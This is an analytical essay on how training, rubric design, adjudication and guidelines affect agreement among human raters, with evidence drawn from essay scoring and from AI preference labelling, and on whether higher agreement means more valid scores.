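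Modern scoring companies both train and select raters, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers 1,329 raters who scored short written answers for an American testing program in 2017. The raters learned a rubric, studied sample answers for each score point and practiced with feedback. To qualify, they then had to match the expert score on at least 70% of the answers in one of two sets of ten, with no score in that set more than one point off. During live scoring, the company mixed in answers that experts had already scored. Across 644,670 scores on these answers, the raters differed from the experts by an average of 0.15 points on a scale of 0 to 2.

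Raters' qualifying results predicted their later accuracy, while their education and scoring experience did not. However, a test of ten answers separates good raters from weak ones only roughly. Leaving aside the rule about distant scores, someone who matches the experts 60% of the time has about a 62% chance of reaching seven out of ten on at least one of two tries. Accuracy here means agreement with experts, so these figures are good evidence that people can learn to reproduce an official standard, but they don't show what the raters looked at when scoring.

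Ideally, a study would train a random half of a large group of raters and then check what influences the scores of both halves, for instance by planting flaws in otherwise identical essays. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014) randomly assigned 66 raters, but only to compare two kinds of training.

### The rubric as an excuse

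Wolfe's best evidence of narrowing was that high-agreement raters used the rubric's words more. The strength of that evidence depends on whether those words guided their judgments, and Lumley's study suggests that raters often choose them after they have made up their minds.

Lumley studied how raters scored the Special Test of English Proficiency, which the Australian government used in the 1990s to help decide whether asylum seekers could get a new permanent visa. He chose four experienced, reliable raters from a pool of 65. They thought aloud while scoring 24 texts on four scales: task fulfilment, conventions of presentation, cohesion and organization, and grammar. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.71 to 0.91. Of their 3,747 comments during scoring, 89% referred to features in the scales. The agreement between raters and their attention to the scales both suggest that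 their training had worked.

One task asked candidates to enter a competition to win a house by describing the house they would like. Two candidates instead explained why they deserved to win one. The first rater gave both texts 1 out of 5 for task fulfilment, though she called one of them "completely comprehensible" and the scale covered clarity and vocabulary as well as relevance. The second rater gave one text a 2 and the longer one a 3, apparently because of its length. The third worried about clarity but not about the relevance of either text, and the fourth penalized only one of them for irrelevance.

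Their trainers had anticipated this kind of problem. They had discussed relevance at length and urged tolerance, and one rater read out a guideline saying an answer was fine "as long as the text has something to do with the topic". The raters still disagreed, because the first rater had in effect narrowed the scale to relevance alone and the others had not.

Another text was short but good. The third rater found nothing wrong with it under the scale's descriptions, and several times seemed about to give it 4s. "I feel like I can't give it a four," she said, because she thought a 4 should have more in it. The scale didn't include length or quantity of ideas. She eventually lowered the score for conventions from 4 to 3, citing a couple of spelling errors.

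Lumley concludes that raters form their own complex impression of a text and then use the scale to justify a score. He studied only four raters, and they probably had more difficulty than usual because he picked texts that had already drawn surprising scores. Still, counting their references to the scale would not have revealed that length influenced that spelling score. The same caution applies to Wolfe's 47% and 34%. Raters who talk like the rubric may have learned to notice what it describes, or just to give reasons that sound acceptable.

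This result is mixed for validity. After training, these raters still noticed things outside the scale, so their attention was broader than their comments suggested. But if a feature can affect scores without appearing in the raters' stated reasons, an examiner can't easily find out whether it should affect them.

### Speed and fairness

In 1984 Davida Charney made the best-known case that this sort of agreement reduces validity. As Lumley summarizes it, she argued that holistic rating has to be quick and superficial to be reliable. On this account, training, peer pressure, monitoring and a fast pace all make scores more alike, while thoughtful reading makes them differ because raters who think about an essay are more likely to form their own response. Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, describes a related worry that hasty raters settle on a first impression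 and never read thoroughly enough to revise it.

Charney's argument is plausible, and it fits the evidence that abstract features lower agreement. It would also explain a puzzle that Thompson raises in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*. English teachers can sort papers quickly and consistently by general impression, but researchers don't know which qualities the teachers respond to. Raters would produce that pattern if they all responded to length or neatness, but also if they all recognized good writing.

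The direct evidence gives Charney less support. Brian Huot had shared the fear that holistic scoring might sacrifice a true rating for a reliable one, but he was reassured when he listened to expert and novice raters think aloud and heard how varied their reactions were and how many topics they raised. In Wolfe's results, the raters who agreed most hardly ever announced a decision before the end, which counts against the idea that agreement depends on snap judgments. However, raters thinking aloud, alone with a tape recorder, read more slowly and know that someone is interested in their reasons. They aren't reading in the way Charney feared, so these studies can't rule out that speed makes ratings less valid.

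There is also a moral reply to Charney, which Diederich had given in 1946. If two raters look for the same things and mark on the same scale, he wrote, students "will be protected against individual quirks of judgment". His later figures make this hard to dispute. A student whose paper could get any of seven grades has a legitimate complaint, however thoughtful each rater was, and cannot choose a rater who appreciates what the paper does well.

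Diederich meant the eight-criterion rating scale he built on the five schools as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers work out why they differed, not as a way to eliminate variety. Used this way, shared criteria would keep raters who focus on ideas and raters who focus on mechanics talking to each other. Critics have charged that the 1961 study "set out to simplify and standardize" the judgment of writing. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, says he was one of those who portrayed the study as reductive, but came to think they had been unfair.

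The fairness argument justifies some training, but it doesn't establish what raters should be trained to value. If every rater marks down unusual arguments, every student faces the same rule, but students who make unusual arguments are always marked down. The fairness argument is much weaker for AI feedback, where no student's mark is at stake and random errors largely cancel out over many labels. A developer therefore has less reason to narrow what raters notice in order to reduce those errors.

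### When a third rater settles a split

Some of the agreement in published figures comes from changing scores after raters disagree, not from training. When two raters' scores are too far apart, many examiners call in a third person and use that person's score to replace or adjust one of the originals. Roger Cherry and Paul Meyer objected in 1993 that this distorts reliability figures, and recommended giving up the practice. O'Neill reports their reasoning that formulas for inter-rater reliability are very sensitive to such changes, even when they affect only a small percentage of scores.

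A made-up set of ten essays on a six-point scale shows how sensitive:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The two raters' scores correlate at 0.43. They differ by more than one point only on essay 10, so the examiner sends it to a third rater, who gives it a 5. Replacing rater B's 2 with that 5 raises the correlation to 0.90, but exact agreement rises only from six essays to seven, and neither rater has become better at reading essays.

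Cherry and Meyer also criticized some researchers for taking their reliability figures from practice sessions, where agreement can be higher than in live scoring. They counted at least eight ways to calculate inter-rater reliability, which can give very different results for the same scores, and found that many researchers never said which they had used.

A third reading of essay 10 can still be worth having, because it may well give the student a fairer score. An examiner could use it while reporting the original 0.43. It would also be worth asking rater B about the 2. It may have been a slip, or B may have been the only one to notice that the essay answered a different question.

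## Can the design of a rubric produce agreement by itself?

Raters usually learn a rubric during training, so it is hard to tell whether the rubric or the training makes them agree. A school writing test in Western Australia came close to separating the two effects, because the examiners trained their raters every year but changed the rubric partway through.

Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied a test in which about 87,000 students wrote a story each year. About 200 raters scored the stories on nine criteria: an overall judgment, spelling, vocabulary, sentence control, punctuation, form of writing, subject matter, text organization, and purpose and audience. They scored punctuation from 0 to 6, spelling from 0 to 5, and the other seven criteria from 0 to 7. Many rubrics are similar grids, with the same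 number of levels for every criterion, because a grid is easy to write and read.

The students were in grades 3 to 9, and their totals could range from 0 to 60 but bunched near 9, 18 and 27, the totals for scoring 1, 2 or 3 on all nine criteria. For about 55% of students, at least seven of the nine scores were identical. In one large high school, about 40% of the students in one year group had totals between 25 and 29. The peaks didn't match the year groups' averages, and reading and mathematics scores for the same population had no such peaks.

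### Looking for the cause

The obvious possible explanation was the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences judgments that should be separate. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after noticing that ratings of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were very highly and very evenly correlated. He concluded that the raters thought of each man as rather good or rather inferior, and that this feeling influenced their ratings of his specific qualities. The Western Australian rubric seemed likely to produce the same effect, since raters had to judge each story as a whole before they scored the other criteria.

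Humphry and Heldsinger tested this by giving each rater only one criterion. Twenty-seven raters scored 632 stories, with nine people scoring each story and none of them seeing the others' scores. The pattern persisted, so it couldn't have come from raters repeating one score across the criteria. Humphry and Heldsinger also concluded that a general impression of the story wasn't the main cause. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a rater who scores only vocabulary still reads the story and may score its vocabulary higher because the story is good.

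Next the researchers looked at the rubric's wording. A story earned a 2 for form of writing if it had a beginning and a complication, and a 2 for text organization if it had two or more connected ideas. Almost any story that meets the first description also meets the second. The researchers rewrote such descriptions to remove the overlap. When 20 raters scored 300 stories with the new wording, the pattern weakened only modestly.

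The grid was the remaining explanation. A team read about 100 sample stories and wrote a separate level for each difference in quality they could see, without deciding in advance how many levels a criterion should have. Vocabulary ended up with seven levels and paragraphing with three. When the examiners used this rubric for about 72,000 students, the peaks that had appeared in each of the previous five years disappeared, and they did not return in the next three.

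Giving every criterion the same number of levels can cause trouble because raters may not be able to see that many differences in each one. If they can distinguish only three standards of paragraphing and the form offers eight, they have to use some other basis to choose among the extra levels. The original levels also came from general descriptions of how students progress, so a rater scoring only one criterion could still have been deciding whether the writer seemed like a "level 3" student. This may be why the pattern survived when nine people shared the work.

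But the redesign changed the criteria as well as the number of levels. It split punctuation into two criteria and replaced several others, for a total of ten. Unequal scales can also hide a halo effect. A rater who finds a story middling in every way might give it 3 out of 6 for vocabulary and 1 out of 2 for paragraphing, and such scores wouldn't pile up at multiples of nine. The disappearance of the peaks is therefore strong evidence that the old design produced them, but weaker evidence that raters had begun to judge each criterion separately. Humphry and Heldsinger have some further support for separate judgment from raters' comments and the patterns of scores across criteria.

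### A more reliable rubric that told examiners less

The new rubric separated students whom the old one had lumped together, yet its reliability index was lower, at about 0.94 compared with 0.96. The index estimates how well total scores distinguish students, given the measurement error. It treats each criterion as separate evidence, so one judgment recorded under nine criteria counts as nine judgments that confirm each other. Humphry and Heldsinger therefore regard the old figure as inflated.

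The small drop in the index may reflect a larger drop in the average correlation between criteria. The formula for averaging raters also works roughly for criteria. By that formula, an index of 0.96 from nine criteria implies an average correlation of about 0.73, and an index of 0.94 from ten criteria implies about 0.61.

This index measures consistency across criteria, not inter-rater agreement, so it doesn't show whether two raters who scored the same story for vocabulary agreed more under the old rubric than under the new one. The trial with one criterion per rater comes closer to measuring agreement because the matching scores came from different people, but those people were scoring different criteria. In AI feedback too, a form can make scores more consistent without adding information. A developer who asks raters to score every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness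 should check whether the three scores ever differ for the same answer.

The evidence on validity is also incomplete. In a separate study, 20 judges each compared about 100 pairs of stories, and a scale built from their choices correlated at 0.92 with scores from the new rubric. The new scores therefore track another measure of writing quality well, but Humphry and Heldsinger give no matching figure for the old rubric, so we don't know whether the new scores track it better than the old ones did.

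### What raters skip when it comes last

The order of the criteria can affect raters too. In an eye-tracking study by Winke and Lim, nine raters looked least at the last criterion, mechanics, and also agreed least on it. Its position or its subject could have been the cause. Ballard (2017) separated the two in *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, a study of 31 undergraduates at Michigan State University who had never rated essays. One group trained on a rubric with columns for content, organization, vocabulary, language use and mechanics, in that order, while the other trained on the same rubric with the columns reversed. Each rater scored 20 essays by learners of English. Five weeks later, each trained on the other version and scored the same essays again.

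Both groups read from left to right, whichever version they had. They were more likely to score mechanics without reading its column when it came last. One group did this on an average of 2.1 of the 20 essays when mechanics was last and 0.6 when it was first, and the other did it on 3.6 and 2.1. The second group spent about twice as long on the column when it came first, 6.5 seconds per essay compared with 3.2. This was the only change in reading time that was statistically significant under Ballard's strict test, and practice may explain some of it, since the group read most columns faster in the second round.

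Agreement hardly changed with the order of the criteria. In the first round, each group was most consistent on whichever criterion came first, with a coefficient of 0.946 for content in one group and for mechanics in the other. When those criteria came last, the coefficients were 0.938 for content and 0.919 for mechanics. Both groups thought organization was the most important criterion, regardless of order. Some raters were skipping the mechanics column when it came last, which an examiner couldn't tell from the 0.919 alone. So layout seems to produce little agreement by itself, but it can influence what novices overlook.

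### What the "required concept" leaves out

Leacock, Gonzalez and Conarroe (2014) changed the wording of a rubric instead of its structure. They replaced a "thorough and accurate explanation" with the "required concept", and both versions also ask for two details. The Center for Assessment presents this rewording as raising agreement without reducing validity.

Suppose a question asks why a lighthouse keeper in a story refuses to leave his post, and the required concept is loyalty. Three students might answer like this:

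- The first writes that the keeper is loyal and lists two supporting details, but explains nothing. The new wording gives this a 3, while the old wording asked for a thorough explanation.
- The second gives the same details but says the keeper is loyal to his captain, when the story makes clear that he is loyal to his dead wife. The old wording penalizes the mistake. Under the new wording, the student has named the concept and might still get a 3.
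- The third uses two details from the passage to argue that the keeper is afraid of the town. If the argument is good, the old wording can reward it, but the new wording can't because the required concept is missing.

Raters would probably agree more about all three under the new wording, since looking for a concept is easier than judging an explanation. Whether validity falls depends on the question's purpose. The new wording may well be better if the question is meant to check whether students noticed the theme of loyalty, because "thorough" then mostly gives raters something to disagree about. But if the purpose is to assess how well students interpret a story, the new wording leaves out much of what the question is supposed to measure. The Center says a revised rubric should reflect the question's purpose and rigor, but gives no evidence of how anyone checked that this one does.

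Narrower criteria can still give more valid scores if they remove enough noise, especially when there is only one rater per answer. Suppose a rewording raises the correlation between two raters from 0.60 to 0.80. One rater's scores become more valid unless the correlation between the raters' shared standard and the construct falls by more than 13%, because √(0.60/0.80) = 0.87. With ten raters per answer, a fall of 2% would cancel the gain.

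To settle the matter, researchers could have separate groups of raters score the same answers under each wording, then see which scores better match an independent measure, such as the students' results on a longer reading test. They could also plant answers like the lighthouse ones. The agreement figures can't settle it because, as the Center's own article warns, agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of rater inaccuracy. Work on AI judges gives another reason for caution. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote disputed parts of rubrics and raised agreement among the judges on one of three datasets, with no detectable gain in agreement with human experts.

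### Raters who overrule the rubric

The worry so far has been that raters follow a rubric too closely, but they can also barely follow it. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, gave more than 300 students in education and business one of two essays on economic globalization. Most of the education students were fairly new teachers. One essay was polished but didn't properly answer any part of the question, and it cited no sources. The other answered every part and cited its sources, but the researchers had planted 20 errors in it, including spelling and grammar mistakes. Each student graded their essay out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one that gave mechanics only 10 points.

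| Raters and essay | Average without rubric | Average with rubric | Standard deviation without | Standard deviation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education, polished essay | 79.6 | 68.0 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| Education, correct essay | 72.8 | 58.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Business, polished essay | 67.8 | 58.4 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| Business, correct essay | 73.1 | 59.2 | 12.6 | 14.9 |

The rubric shifted the comparison towards the polished essay in both groups, though it should have helped the correct one. The polished essay's lead grew from about 7 points to 9.5 among the education students, and the correct essay's lead shrank from 5 points to less than 1 among the business students. These shifts are small, and the one among the education students could be due to chance.

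The scores for each criterion suggest a halo effect. Raters gave the polished essay an average of 8.7 points out of 15 for citations, though it had none. They also gave it 18.2 out of 25 for answering the question, compared with 16.1 for the essay that did answer it. In these figures, the polished essay led by 9.4 points overall, and only 2.5 of those came from mechanics. Its averages need some caution because they come from 287 gradings, only 156 of which are from the two groups in the table.

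The rubric also made scores more spread out, so it failed to produce even superficial agreement, possibly because the raters already shared a habit of scoring respectable work in the 70s and adding up five separate scores disrupted it. Hardly any of them had trained on this rubric. Among Wolfe's trained raters, those who agreed most also used the rubric's words most. The study therefore shows that giving a rubric to mostly untrained raters isn't enough to produce agreement, but it can't show how trained raters would have scored. It also used only one essay of each kind, and students rarely combine good prose with a bad answer. That combination is more common in AI feedback, where a fluent answer can easily be wrong.

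### Expert rubrics for AI answers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test, *JudgmentBench*, with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They had a language model write answers to each task at three levels of quality by telling it how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance to show. Each lawyer scored answers with a rubric on some tasks and chose the better of two answers on others. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, and other experts reviewed them.

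When lawyers chose directly, they picked the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they used the rubrics, they gave the higher-level answer the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. Judgments also took more than twice as long with the rubrics (a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9). In about three-quarters of the comparisons between levels on a single criterion, the two answers got the same points, so most rubric items did not reflect the differences that the researchers had built in.

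This looks like construct underrepresentation, but the better answers were also longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs after reversing which answer was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the direct choices' advantage over guessing. Without that share, the direct choices would be right about 56% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54%. This adjustment may be too large, because a thorough legal answer often has to be long. Still, much of the direct choices' success may come from a preference for length. The same may be true of the 0.92 correlation in Western Australia, where judges comparing stories may have favored longer ones. The rubrics in the legal study may also have rewarded good qualities that the researchers hadn't varied.

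A bad rubric can also lead raters to agree on the wrong answer. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators judged 100 pairs of AI answers, once with rubrics written by people and once with rubrics generated by a language model. They struggled with the generated rubrics, and a model doing the same task fell from 83% accuracy with the human rubrics to 54% with the generated ones. One generated rubric put following the user's literal instructions above safety, so content that broke the safety policy was accepted. Two raters who applied that rubric carefully would agree on the unsafe answer.

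## How do AI developers get preference raters to agree?

AI developers use most of the examiners' methods. They test raters before hiring them, give them written guidelines, train them on items with set answers, and drop people whose choices stray too far. OpenAI took these methods more seriously after an early project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), produced summaries that its raters liked much more than its researchers did. Freelance raters picked the best of several texts, and the data company Scale mixed in benchmark items to track each rater's performance. Even so, a rater and a researcher picked the same text only 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. The raters also tended to prefer summaries that copied passages from the original.

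### Learning to match the researchers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes OpenAI's next attempt. The researchers wanted a model whose summaries of Reddit posts were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired raters because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves, so it made sense to want raters who would make the same choices they would.

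In one summarization project, researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early raters, then wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. During the real work, 10–20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they differed. Raters could raise difficult comparisons in a chat room, at office hours or sometimes on a video call. The researchers fired the lowest performers, but excluding the labels of workers with poorer agreement didn't improve the reward model.

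On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error are large enough that the true rates could easily be equal. The training therefore succeeded in bringing raters about as close to the researchers as the researchers were to one another, but the researchers did not share a single standard. Two researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. They may have corrected each other's mistakes, or the more persuasive researcher may have won, and the agreement rate can't distinguish between the two.

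Some of the procedure probably made raters notice more. Before seeing the original post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. The instructions also listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. But they included no firm rule for weighing one quality against another. Raters were expected to learn how to do that "through practice and feedback on our website", so they learned part of the standard by being corrected.

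### Hiring for agreement or for good conversation

OpenAI also screened raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the test for candidates to label the training data. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked AI answers, and the researchers set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own labels on each task. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts. To widen the team's coverage, the researchers asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge, so the test did not select only for agreement with the researchers.

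Choosing raters who agree with the researchers evidently doesn't guarantee that they will agree with each other. Raters screened for agreement with the researchers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same vendors, hired without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. This doesn't show that screening lowered agreement, because the groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, the screened raters might have noticed more sensitive content to disagree about.

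InstructGPT's raters also followed different priorities at different stages. The instructions for labelling training data put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but the instructions for the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A rater who followed both sets of instructions perfectly would have to reverse some choices between the two stages. Even perfect agreement on the training labels would have been agreement about a construct that the developer cared about less.

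The researchers also narrowed the criteria somewhat. Raters at first judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this took too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The researchers replaced the question with more specific ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. The new form still asked about harmful advice, which should cover a doubled dose of paracetamol.

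For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic reviewed the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the early data, and chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the AI were. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges of the AI's answers. They let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking.

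| Raters | Main basis for selection | Agreement with researchers | Agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Speed and agreement with researchers | 77% | 72% |
| InstructGPT, screened (2022) | Agreement with researchers, writing, range of topics | at least about 75% on the entry test | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, unscreened (2022) | No screening test | – | 77.3% |
| Anthropic (2022) | Quality of their conversations | about 63% | – |

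These figures can't be used to rank the programmes, because the tasks differed. Raters can check a summary against the original post, but they have nothing similar to check an open-ended conversation against. Anthropic's researchers called their 63% agreement poor, though they also suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons they used to calculate it were a bad sample.

Relying on crowdworkers seems to have partly worked. The largest reward model trained on their choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. We would expect this if many of the workers' errors were random and cancelled out in training. But the workers also shared some errors, such as often preferring answers with web links that didn't work. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts.

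Developers can also raise agreement by splitting up the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, and their agreement with the researchers also rose. Because the developer keeps both answers, the two narrower questions can still cover everything the original was meant to measure. However, the developer, rather than the raters, then decides during training how to trade helpfulness against safety.

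### What developers disclose now

Many developers now buy preference labels from outside companies. According to Lambert, the buyer and the vendor usually agree on long instructions that cover priorities and corner cases, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches. A typical contract might run for six weeks, with the first weeks spent on further calibration, and the buyer can expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. Agreement measured only on the labels the buyer keeps would be a poor guide to how much raters differed at the start.

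*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the traditional routine for labelling projects generally. Several annotators label the same documents in a pilot, and the organisers measure agreement and revise the guidelines to resolve ambiguities. Annotators who join later label a small set with known answers. If agreement is too low, the organisers retrain the annotators or, preferably, revise the guidelines again. Agreement therefore partly determines when revision stops, so a project that follows this routine will tend to report high agreement whether or not the last revision improved the labels.

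NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is one of the better-documented recent datasets. NVIDIA published the annotation guidelines and reported that three to five people judged each item, with higher entry requirements for the specialist subsets. It also reported that the final label averages the three scores that agree most, so an outlying score may not count. According to Lambert, though, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

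*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists choices developers must make, including whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected responses and whether to check labels by agreement between raters or against the designers' own answers. Developers make these choices very differently, and the justifications in their technical reports are often "partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". An outsider who reads that raters agreed 75% of the time usually can't find out how many candidates failed the entry test or what the agreement rate was before calibration.

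*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each label. Two raters might both reject an answer, one because it is unsafe and the other because it is too long, and their labels would count as agreement.

### One view or many

Whether developers should want raters to agree depends partly on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one view set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, but a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

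Disagreement between descriptive raters may be what the researcher wanted to find, or it may be a mistake. If prescriptive raters disagree, someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate.

To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group received different instructions. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

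| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

The short definition made little difference. People who had it tended to disagree about the same posts as people giving their personal views, so they were probably using their own judgment too. The detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement, and because people were assigned to groups at random, neither selection nor experience can explain the increase. Research on essay scoring has little evidence this clean. The experiment doesn't test whether the guidelines' criteria for hate speech were good, and Röttger and colleagues don't treat either guideline-based or personal annotation as better in general.

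Raw agreement was similar for the screened InstructGPT raters (72.6%) and the Twitter raters in the first row (73.90%), but kappa also accounts for chance agreement. Chance agreement was about 67% for the Twitter posts because most of them got the same label. It is 50% when two answers are equally likely to win, so 72.6% gives a kappa of about 0.45.

OpenAI's summary project was prescriptive, since raters were supposed to choose as the researchers would. Anthropic's project leaned descriptive, but its training procedure treated the workers' different ideas of helpfulness as measurements of one thing. Röttger and colleagues warn against this middle ground, in which labels neither capture the range of people's views nor consistently reflect one view.

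### When the written policy is the construct

There is a good argument that agreement on prescriptive labels is evidence of validity. If a developer writes a policy and wants a chatbot that follows it, the construct is compliance with the policy, and a rater's personal idea of a good answer is irrelevant. The developer should therefore narrow raters' attention to what the policy covers. If raters who work separately keep reaching the same verdict, the policy is probably clear and they are probably applying it. And if the developer publishes the policy, outsiders can read it and object, which they can't do with the private tastes of 40 contractors.

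I think this argument is right as far as it goes, but it needs the raters to agree because of what the policy says.

Raters can also share habits that the written criteria don't mention. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares human scores with those of AI judges working from the criteria. In one case, the human raters had apparently learned in training to judge error frequency by the standards of English learners in grades 8 to 12. The AI judges scored about one to two points lower on average and matched the human score exactly at most 19% of the time.

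In another case, two sets of conversations used the same definition of an interesting reply. The AI judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 points below the humans on one set, but no more than 0.31 below on the other. Perhaps the humans were comparing each reply with the others in its set. These conventions are the study's inferences from the scores, so raters may not have followed them. It may be sensible to judge learners as learners, but someone who read only the criterion wouldn't know that raters were doing it.

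Policies also have gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in model specifications, the documents that AI companies write to describe how their models should behave. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. Twelve models answered each request, and an AI system scored each answer from 0 (extremely opposed to a value) to 6 (extremely in favour of it). The researchers treated a wide spread of scores as a sign that the models diverged on that request.

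The researchers then checked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Three AI judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the whole specification and voted on whether each answer complied. All five models passed on 76.1% of a random sample of requests, but on only 17.9% of requests where their answers diverged widely. All five failed on 1.1% of the random sample and 5.1% of the requests with wide divergence. When every model fails despite giving quite different answers, the specification's requirements may conflict.

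The judges often disagreed about whether an answer complied with the specification. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the 5,000 answers. Given how often each judge flagged problems, they would have agreed on 51% to 54% by chance. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the specification rather than to oversights.

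One user, for example, wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's judge passed it because it introduced no scientific falsehoods, while Anthropic's judge marked it as violating the requirement to be factual because it deliberately omitted two well-established theories. If OpenAI added a rule about omissions, the judges would probably agree. But the rule would be a new decision about what the chatbot should do, and agreement in applying it wouldn't show that the decision was right.

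Full agreement could also hide a gap in the specification. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The compliance check passed them all because the specification wasn't detailed enough to distinguish useful refusals from useless ones.

These requests were designed to be hard, and the judges were AI systems that hadn't been calibrated together. Trained people might agree more, particularly on ordinary requests. Guidelines can therefore still be defended for cases that a policy plainly covers. Where the policy leaves gaps, high agreement would have to come from something else, such as a convention the raters had learned or a taste they shared.

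### Examples and formats

Guidelines usually include examples, and people can learn more from an example than its author intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 sets of test questions for language models. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions that included sample questions. On average, about 73% of a dataset's sample questions shared one simple pattern, such as opening with "How long", and about 61% of the crowdworkers' questions had the same pattern.

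Questions about duration may resemble each other partly because there are only so many ways to ask about it. So Parmar and colleagues asked ten participants to write questions for two tasks, with and without sample questions in the instructions. With samples, 68% of the questions about duration followed the "How long" pattern, compared with 38% without them. For the other task, the most common pattern, "What is the name", accounted for 32% with samples and 8% without. This was a small experiment about writing questions, so it is only indirect evidence about judging answers. But if the better answer in every sample pair happened to use bullet points, raters might well start to favour bullet points, and their agreement would probably rise.

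The form that raters fill in can also affect agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 items from Anthropic's data, each with two answers to the same conversation. In one format, students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose the better one or neither, and said how large the difference was. The same two students judged each item in both formats.

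Overall agreement was similar in the two formats. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for direct comparisons. This result is useful because developers often prefer comparisons because they think people make them more reliably. However, the students mostly disagreed on different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

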